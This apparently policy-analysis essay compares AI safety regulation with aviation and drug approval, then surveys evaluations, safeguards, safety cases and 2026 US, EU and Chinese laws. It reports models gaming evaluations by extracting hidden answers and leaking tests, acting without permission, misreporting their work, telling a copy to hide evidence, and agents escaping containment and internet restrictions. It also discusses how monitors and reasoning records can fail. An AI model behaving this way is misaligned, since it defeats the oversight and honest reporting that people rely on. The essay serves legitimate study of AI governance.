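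The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults, because the manufacturer can put the computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies. The system also has to be fairly simple. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* says that an accurate analysis is practical only when the system has few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways.

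Design faults are different, because people who solve the same problem tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average each version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A manufacturer therefore can't reach one in a billion by having several teams write the software and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Littlewood similarly concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that anyone can claim only relatively modest levels of reliability for software on scientific grounds.

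So aviation has no statistical proof that its software meets the target either. Engineers rely on code review, automated analysis and testing. This has worked very well, partly because they can read the code and know what each part is supposed to do.

An AI developer can copy some of this, for instance by having one model monitor another. But two models trained by similar methods on similar data probably share some blind spots, so nobody should multiply their failure rates together without good evidence that they fail independently.

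Aviation regulators have not finished writing standards for AI in their own field, even though the systems have a defined job and the industry has a century of experience. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) traces the work of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The agency set up a task force in October 2018, published its first usable guidance in December 2021 for the least autonomous uses of machine learning, and planned to publish guidance for fully autonomous systems in 2028.

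### What evaluations can show

An evaluation is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it is able to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools, and users will have months to find methods that work better.

Tests that find problems are already affecting decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Recognizing this as a bad sign did not require a theory of safe AI.

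Measuring a model's capabilities has become harder. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take a human between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

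In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code that revealed hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how these attempts were scored.

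| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

If a law had required prior approval for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. Each rule is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a flaw in the test also takes skill, and that skill ought to worry a regulator.

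METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This expert judgement may well be sensible, but it is not a finding that two inspectors could reach separately by following the same instructions.

Part of the trouble was that the tasks were too short. Tasks that take people a day at most can't show much about a model that might manage a week's work, and once METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data on several of the longest tasks. An aircraft regulator can require the same load test on a wing for decades, but if a legislature wrote an AI test into a statute, the test might be useless before the first court case.

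A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not publish how often this occurred, and awareness alone does not show that a model changed its behaviour. But if a model did behave differently because it recognised a test, more testing of the same kind would not reveal the change.

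This makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaves much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The same problem will arise with whatever OpenAI releases after GPT-6.1 Astra. A better score on the honesty tests would be welcome, but the score alone would not show whether the model was more honest or just better at passing the tests.

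METR argues that no outsider can determine the risk of loss of control by testing a finished model shortly before release. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining developers' internal incidents, whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse ones, and whether a company's own AI agents could get away with causing serious harm. This would require far more access than evaluators usually have.

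### Capability thresholds

If a standard can't require proof of safety, it can still require several other things. The one with the most support is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of company policies for managing such risks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one. Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national regulation, also based on capabilities, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

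A capability threshold is closer to the actual danger than a compute threshold, and it suits evaluations, which are good at showing that a model has an ability. If a model shows the ability in a test, the duties apply. The weakness is that a model may count as harmless because nobody found the right prompt. A legislature could partly address this by applying the duties unless the developer can rule the ability out. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was already strengthening its safeguards when it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

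But the threshold does not show that the safeguards are good enough. This mattered less some years ago. Before February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that evaluations were a sufficient argument against certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. That argument weakens as models get closer to having those abilities, and developers then have to show that a capable model will not do harm, which is much harder.

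### Required safeguards

A law could instead name the protections that a developer must have. Inspectors can check many of these without understanding the model, and could agree on, for example, whether a computer cluster has an internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several protections that the company has adopted. OpenAI trains frontier models with no live internet access, isolates them inside virtual machines and cuts the cluster off from outside networks. Teams of its strongest models then try to get out.

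Bloomfield and Rushby favour this general approach. They call such a protection a guard, a simple and well-tested mechanism that keeps a complicated system within safe limits. For example, operators can protect a nuclear reactor by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following everything that happens in the core. In early 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or several layers of defence. OpenAI now describes four layers of protection, so practice has moved closer to what they recommend.

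Modest targets are also much easier to test under the 3/*n* rule. If a standard required a monitoring system to catch at least 99 per cent of attempts to break out, an inspector could plant 300 such attempts. If the monitor caught all of them, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it met the target for attempts of that kind. Three layers that each missed 1 per cent would let through only one attempt in a million if they failed independently, but they might not, for the reasons that Knight and Leveson's experiment brought out. A very capable model might also try something that the inspector had not thought of.

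Containment has already failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI says this showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. In September, according to the report that Zvi quotes, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. A required safeguard can make escape less likely, but an inspector who confirms it is in place has not shown that it will hold against the next model.

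Some useful safeguards restrict how models are trained. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR praises OpenAI for not penalising its models in training for what they write in that reasoning. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might keep cheating but stop writing about it. A rule against such penalties would cost little, and inspectors could check compliance in the training records. The rule would preserve the reasoning as a source of evidence, but it would not make the model behave better.

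### Process standards

A process standard specifies the work a developer must do, but not the result it must achieve. It might require a written analysis of hazards, tests at fixed stages, records of every incident and a named person who signs the decision to go ahead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's procedures to Californian and European law, draws on existing standards of this type, including ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

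This option is the easiest to write and audit. It stops a company from skipping important work under commercial pressure, and it gives investigators a record when something goes wrong. But a developer could conscientiously do everything on the list and still release a dangerous model. Boeing followed a far more demanding process than any that exists for AI and still produced an unsafe plane, the 737 MAX.

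### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer explains why all the work, taken together, keeps risk at an acceptable level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries have long used them, but in March 2026 the paper still called the debate about them in frontier AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the modest principle that developers should be able to say why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

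The advantage over a checklist is that the argument has to fit the particular system, and a reader can look for its weakest step. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone who fears that a civil nuclear reactor will explode like a bomb. The best answer is that the core does not contain enough fissile material, which is a far stronger argument than an estimate that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, "the model cannot send its own files to the internet because there is no connection" is a stronger argument than "the model has not tried to do so in our tests". Most of the arguments available for a model in public use are of the weaker kind.

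Attempts to write such a case have revealed large gaps. In October 2024 *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketched an argument that a model would not cause a catastrophe by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Researchers from several leading safety organisations took part, and they said the sketch lacked crucial details that a strong case would need. One gap follows directly from the testing arithmetic. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a fault may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur once the model is in use.

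Safety cases can also encourage bad reasoning, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons for thinking so. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record every serious doubt in the case and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also want people to write opposing cases arguing that the system is unsafe. A law could require both, although the opposing case would be more convincing if someone outside the developer wrote it.

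On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task, and OpenAI's agents got past the internet restrictions during this stage that September. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the training run, and how they investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

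The proposal has two strengths. It applies before release, when SB 53 requires little more than summaries of risk assessments. It also applies in the setting a developer knows best, where much of the safety case can rest on physical and network isolation. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications. A good safety case for the last training run may not hold for the next one, because the model will be better at escaping.

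By 18 November OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The company's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A legislature could turn this into law by forbidding a run to continue until an outside body had accepted the safety case. Zvi doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully carried out, which seems about right.

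### Good practice without proof

A supporter of early regulation could reply that it is a mistake to demand proof, because safety regulators rarely have it. The FAA approves evacuation equipment without calculating the odds of an evacuation. It also approves flight software even though testing cannot show that the software is as reliable as it needs to be. In 1993, Butler and Finelli predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless the methods for designing and verifying such software changed greatly. More than thirty years later, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that no modern aircraft accident had come from a failure of verification. Careful specification, review and testing gave much better results than anyone could have proved in advance. If regulators had insisted on proof, they would have blocked a very safe technology.

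This argument refutes the claim that a standard is worthless unless it can guarantee safety. It is weaker evidence that current AI practices will work equally well. Aircraft engineers knew what their code was for, changed it slowly, and could learn which practices mattered from a long record of failures. AI developers have used most of their present safeguards for a few years at most, on models that they replace every few months. Bloomfield and Rushby add that more effort alone does not make methods that are good enough for everyday software good enough for critical systems.

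For training and internal use, a legislature could still require some safeguards now, including isolation from the internet, monitors that catch a stated share of planted attempts, an honest record of incidents and a written safety case that doesn't omit doubts. Such a standard would probably reduce the risk, but not to below a known level, which is what an aeroplane's type certificate is supposed to mean.

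How cautious the standard should be depends on the consequences of a wrong approval. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether recovery would be possible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours if users discover a dangerous ability. Nobody can recall a model whose files are on thousands of private computers, or one that has escaped and copied itself elsewhere. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a model that can be withdrawn, and ask for much stronger evidence before allowing anything that might make a model impossible to recall.

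## What AI safety laws require, from disclosure to prior approval

In 2023 OpenAI publicly favoured licensing for powerful frontier models. Opinion then moved away from licensing, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later consensus around a milder requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework. By December 2026 licensing was before Congress again, along with several weaker measures and a complete ban.

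The table arranges the main laws and proposals by how much they let a government compel.

| Kind of law | Examples | What a developer must do | If it doesn't | What has to exist first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | White House accord; June 2026 order | Hire an auditor; let the government see a model early | No legal penalty | Willing companies |
| Disclosure | SB 53 (California); RAISE Act (New York); EU AI Act | Publish or file safety plans; report incidents | Fines | A list of harms, and people able to read the reports |
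| Compulsory audit | SB 315 (Illinois) | Let an independent auditor check its compliance | Depends on the statute | Enough competent auditors |
| Power to stop | FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act draft; Anthropic's draft | Obey an order to halt a model | Penalties or a court order | Evidence of danger that will stand up to challenge |
| Prior approval | MONITOR Act; China's registration rules | Get permission before release | No lawful release | A test that separates acceptable models from the rest |
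| Prohibition | Sanders and Casar bills | Not build superintelligence | Severe penalties | A definition that works before anyone has built it |

The stronger measures generally need more of the groundwork. For example, a licensing office has little to base its decisions on if it can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Voluntary commitments

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. CNA reported that officials and companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By the end of December, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should have announced a process for controls that keep its models out of computer systems they are not supposed to enter. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have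 a board committee review their compliance by then.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. The companies write those standards, and they would not break any law by missing a date.

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also makes participation voluntary for developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to develop a framework for early government access to frontier models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

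In practice, the review soon began to look like approval. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 with open access, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says this formalised government approval of frontier releases.

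OpenAI could presumably have refused, but few companies want to defy a government that is also a large customer. Informal approval like this lets the government hold back a dangerous model without waiting for Congress. But it requires no published test, stated reasons or right of appeal, so an official could use it just as easily against a company the president dislikes.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

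California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

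These laws work mainly by making companies' promises public. Employees can then see when their company breaks a promise, rivals and researchers can compare promises across companies, and the state has something definite to enforce. But a company can comply by following its own framework even if that framework is weak.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model,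 though most of the Act's requirements for developers concern assessment and reporting.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. It names four risks that developers must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, but they can release the model without waiting for an answer. Following the code, like following the FAA's guidance on failure probabilities, is one accepted way of complying with the law. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance by some other means. The code differs from the FAA's guidance in letting each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

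### Compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Tam says requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. These audits can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run or left an incident out of its reports. But a developer can still pass if the test it promised was a poor one.

California has begun to prepare for AI audits but does not yet generally require them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations (private bodies that assess models for safety) and the other a state register of AI auditors. Under recommendations Governor Newsom published in November, the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state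 could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

If the state wrote the standards, auditors would no longer check a company against its own rules. The main difficulty would be writing those standards.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act, which proposed audits by federally licensed organisations and penalties of $1 million per violation. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is reasonable, since an auditor who moves between rival companies learns valuable information about each. But confidentiality rules can address much of this risk, as they do for financial auditors.

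### The power to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill would require transparency reports and incident reports to the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

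*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three serious proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to stop a model would have to argue in each case that it met the definition of catastrophic risk, because the official could not point to a requirement that the developer had failed to meet.

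The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would fill that gap. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models themselves, whereas FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verification organisations. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, though most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

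Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model much harder. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says the bill arguably makes preventing a dangerous release harder than it is today.

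Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed stronger legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposal he outlined on 30 November included independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access", and government authority to block unsafe models.

Requiring officials to go to a judge first protects a company from an official with a grudge, and the GPT-5.6 episode makes that protection look more valuable. But a judge may take days, and a model spreading through other companies' computers may need to be stopped sooner. Aviation law has a sensible compromise, in which the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate immediately in an emergency and the holder can then appeal to the NTSB. An AI law could likewise let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once and give the developer a hearing within days.

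Developers must also be physically able to obey a stop order. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require them to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. A developer would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and ten times that if it ignored an emergency order. The shutdown requirement is one of the easier ones to check, since an inspector can ask the developer to run a drill. But it doesn't help with copies of a model on computers the developer doesn't control.

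### Prior approval

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Licensing and a power to stop releases have different defaults when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. If the government has only a power to stop releases, the developer can release the model unless an official intervenes, whereas under licensing the developer must wait for an official to approve it. Since evaluations of frontier models often give inconclusive results, more releases might depend on this default than on the test results.

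The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, falls between disclosure and prior approval. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first deployment and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

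The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means that models are approved by default when an understaffed agency falls behind. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release gate can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, has the capacity to enforce it. It adds that with about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

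Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would license AI companies as well as models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and companies would have to renew their federal charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval. The framework does not yet define "AI company".

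China already has a form of prior approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require anyone who offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a company can't launch a chatbot until the regulator accepts the filing.

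The accompanying technical standard requires the developer to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of the questions tested. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse.

Regulators have approved hundreds of services this way, so a large country can license AI without closing down its industry. But the Chinese test suits harms that a reader can judge in seconds. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination and insults. A 10 per cent failure rate might be tolerable for rude answers, but it would be far too high for help with a biological weapon. Regulators also learn hardly anything from the test about whether a model would escape.

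### The comparison with drug approval

People who favour licensing often cite the US Food and Drug Administration. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use "approval regulation" to mean a system that requires a minimum level of experimentation and bases licensing decisions at least partly on it.

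A major advantage of prior approval is that it makes companies produce evidence. A drug company must get permission before it first tests a drug on people. It then usually runs three phases of trials, each larger than the last, and the regulator can still refuse the drug at the end. Few companies would pay for these trials if they could sell the drug without them. Requiring a licence for frontier models could similarly push developers to invest in better evaluations, which might supply some of the missing groundwork.

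Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless find four problems with applying drug-style approval to AI. One is that the product is hard to define. Drug approval covers a particular molecule, at a stated dose, for a stated disease. But a developer can alter a model with further training, and a customer can connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say what the agency has approved. A licence could cover one version with named safeguards and lapse after a substantial modification, roughly as Gottheimer's bill provides. This only partly solves the problem, because a strict definition of "substantial" would send every update to the agency, while a loose one would let important changes go unreviewed.

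They also face deep uncertainty, because nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the harms or even list them all. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below about one in a thousand for similar patients. No such sample exists for how people will use a model, or for what it might do with abilities that no earlier model had. Supporters can answer that drug agencies also approve products without knowing their rare effects, and keep monitoring them after they go on sale. That answer is reasonable when a recall can stop the harm, but weak otherwise.

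Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the risks of AI may be transmissible. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but an escaped model or an engineered virus could hurt anyone, and the harm might start during testing. This is an argument for copying more than the last step of drug approval and including an earlier check, such as the permission drug law requires before the first human trial.

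The remaining difficulty is that one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build the product. This matters less when a frontier developer runs its model on its own computers, and much more when anyone can download the model's files.

Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better testing, could overcome some of the problems with approval. The history of the drug agency supports a gradual approach. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, much as in Gottheimer's bill. Even under this weak rule, a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Congress did not require positive approval or proof of effectiveness until 1962.

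An AI licence issued today would rest on expert opinion, because no standard exists for the experts to apply. Licensing could still be worthwhile for models that nobody could recall after a mistake. The main danger is that the public would assume a licensed model had met an established safety standard, as a certified aircraft has.

### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bills would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safeguards, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026).

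The permanent ban and the pause need different groundwork. To enforce the ban, officials must recognise superintelligence before anyone finishes building it, and there is no agreed test for that. They would probably have to ban something measurable instead, such as training runs above a certain size. The pause is easier to define because it applies to development now. It also shifts the time pressure onto developers, who could not continue until the safeguards existed and so would have a strong interest in helping to create them.

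Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe development is possible. Casar replies that slowing down is not enough. Their disagreement depends largely on whether other countries would stop too and how likely developers are to keep control of their models.

### How thresholds decide who is covered

Most of these laws apply only to developers above some threshold of computation or money.

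| Law or proposal | Computation | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations | None in the basic definition |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
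| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

A developer can estimate a model's training computation in advance with the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of adjustable settings the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion settings at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By this formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet DeepSeek reported that the model did about as well as leading American models on many tests.

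A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a model equal to one that once took 10^26 operations needs only about 1.1 × 10^25, and California's law no longer covers it. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each task. A count of training operations leaves out much of the benefit of these methods.

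Cheaper chips bring more companies under a threshold set in operations, because more of them can afford to cross it, but they weaken a threshold set in dollars. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. When the price of computing halves, a developer can do twice as many operations before the Kill Switch Act applies.

Revenue thresholds exempt universities and start-ups from the paperwork, but they also exempt well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover those laboratories. The revenue test in the Kill Switch Act looks like a serious mistake. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the Act applies only if the operator earned $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, and developers now replace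 their models every few months, so the newest and most capable ones might never be covered.

The best remedy is probably to let an agency revise the compute thresholds and cover a particular model when tests show dangerous abilities. Under the EU's version of this, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk.

### Models that never leave the company

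A law that applies only at release does not cover internal deployment, which may last for months. During that time the model may write the company's software, run on its network and help build its successor. An escape would also matter most under these conditions.

As drafted, the Kill Switch Act might well not apply to the event that prompted it, the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

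China's rules cover only services for the public. The EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act's preamble leaves some doubt about whether they apply to models that stay inside a company. MONITOR would require approval before release. The original FRONTIER Act was broader in this respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk covered the development, storage and use of a model.

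A release rule could even make the problem worse. If releasing a model brings inspections and delay, a developer has more reason to keep its best model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act draft would have evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. Amodei's outline would start earlier, with a risk assessment before training. It is hard to define when internal deployment begins, because researchers try out many unfinished versions and no agency could examine them all. A workable rule might apply when a developer first gives a model access to its main code or network, or first uses it for a large share of AI research.

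### A limit on the rate of progress

The SAFE AI Act draft is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

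To limit capability directly, CAISI would have to measure it. Suppose it chose METR's time horizon and allowed one doubling every six months. METR's first two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 and 71 hours, differ only in how METR treated cheating, but they are about 2.65 doublings apart, or almost 16 months of permitted growth. The scoring rule could therefore matter more than anything the developer did. A company near its limit would also have a reason to test its model badly. And a developer can't be certain how capable a model will be before training it.

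Inputs are easier to count. An inspector can check how much computation a training run used, or how many AI agents worked on the next model. But a limit on inputs doesn't restrict progress from better methods, which AI systems that do research may be especially good at finding.

Amodei suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. This requires little more than tracking the dates and checking what the model is doing. If a model would otherwise help to produce its successor in six months, a 90-day wait would extend that to about nine months and cut the pace by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. California's recommendations also include a power to cap this kind of self-improvement.

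These limits give evaluators and safety researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, although the limits don't make any particular model safe. The extra time is valuable because evaluations go out of date quickly.

### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has caused as much argument as the safety rules themselves. Congress can let states demand more than the federal standard (a floor) or forbid them to (a ceiling).

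The case for a ceiling is that a company should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model, because conflicting duties cost money and take safety staff away from other work. The case against is that a weak federal law with a ceiling could leave the country with less protection than it has now, because the states have the only binding frontier AI laws in the United States.

The Great American AI Act draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new state requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November,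 Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that protect people less than federal law does.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also set a minimum standard. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block models, while preempting state AI laws.

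The best argument for a ceiling holds only if the federal law is strong and in force. If Congress overrode state laws on the day of enactment but its own rules began 18 months later, developers would have few binding duties in between. Congress could avoid this by overriding each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. A floor also gives some protection against mistakes in the federal law, which are likely because standards are so new.

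### What Congress might pass

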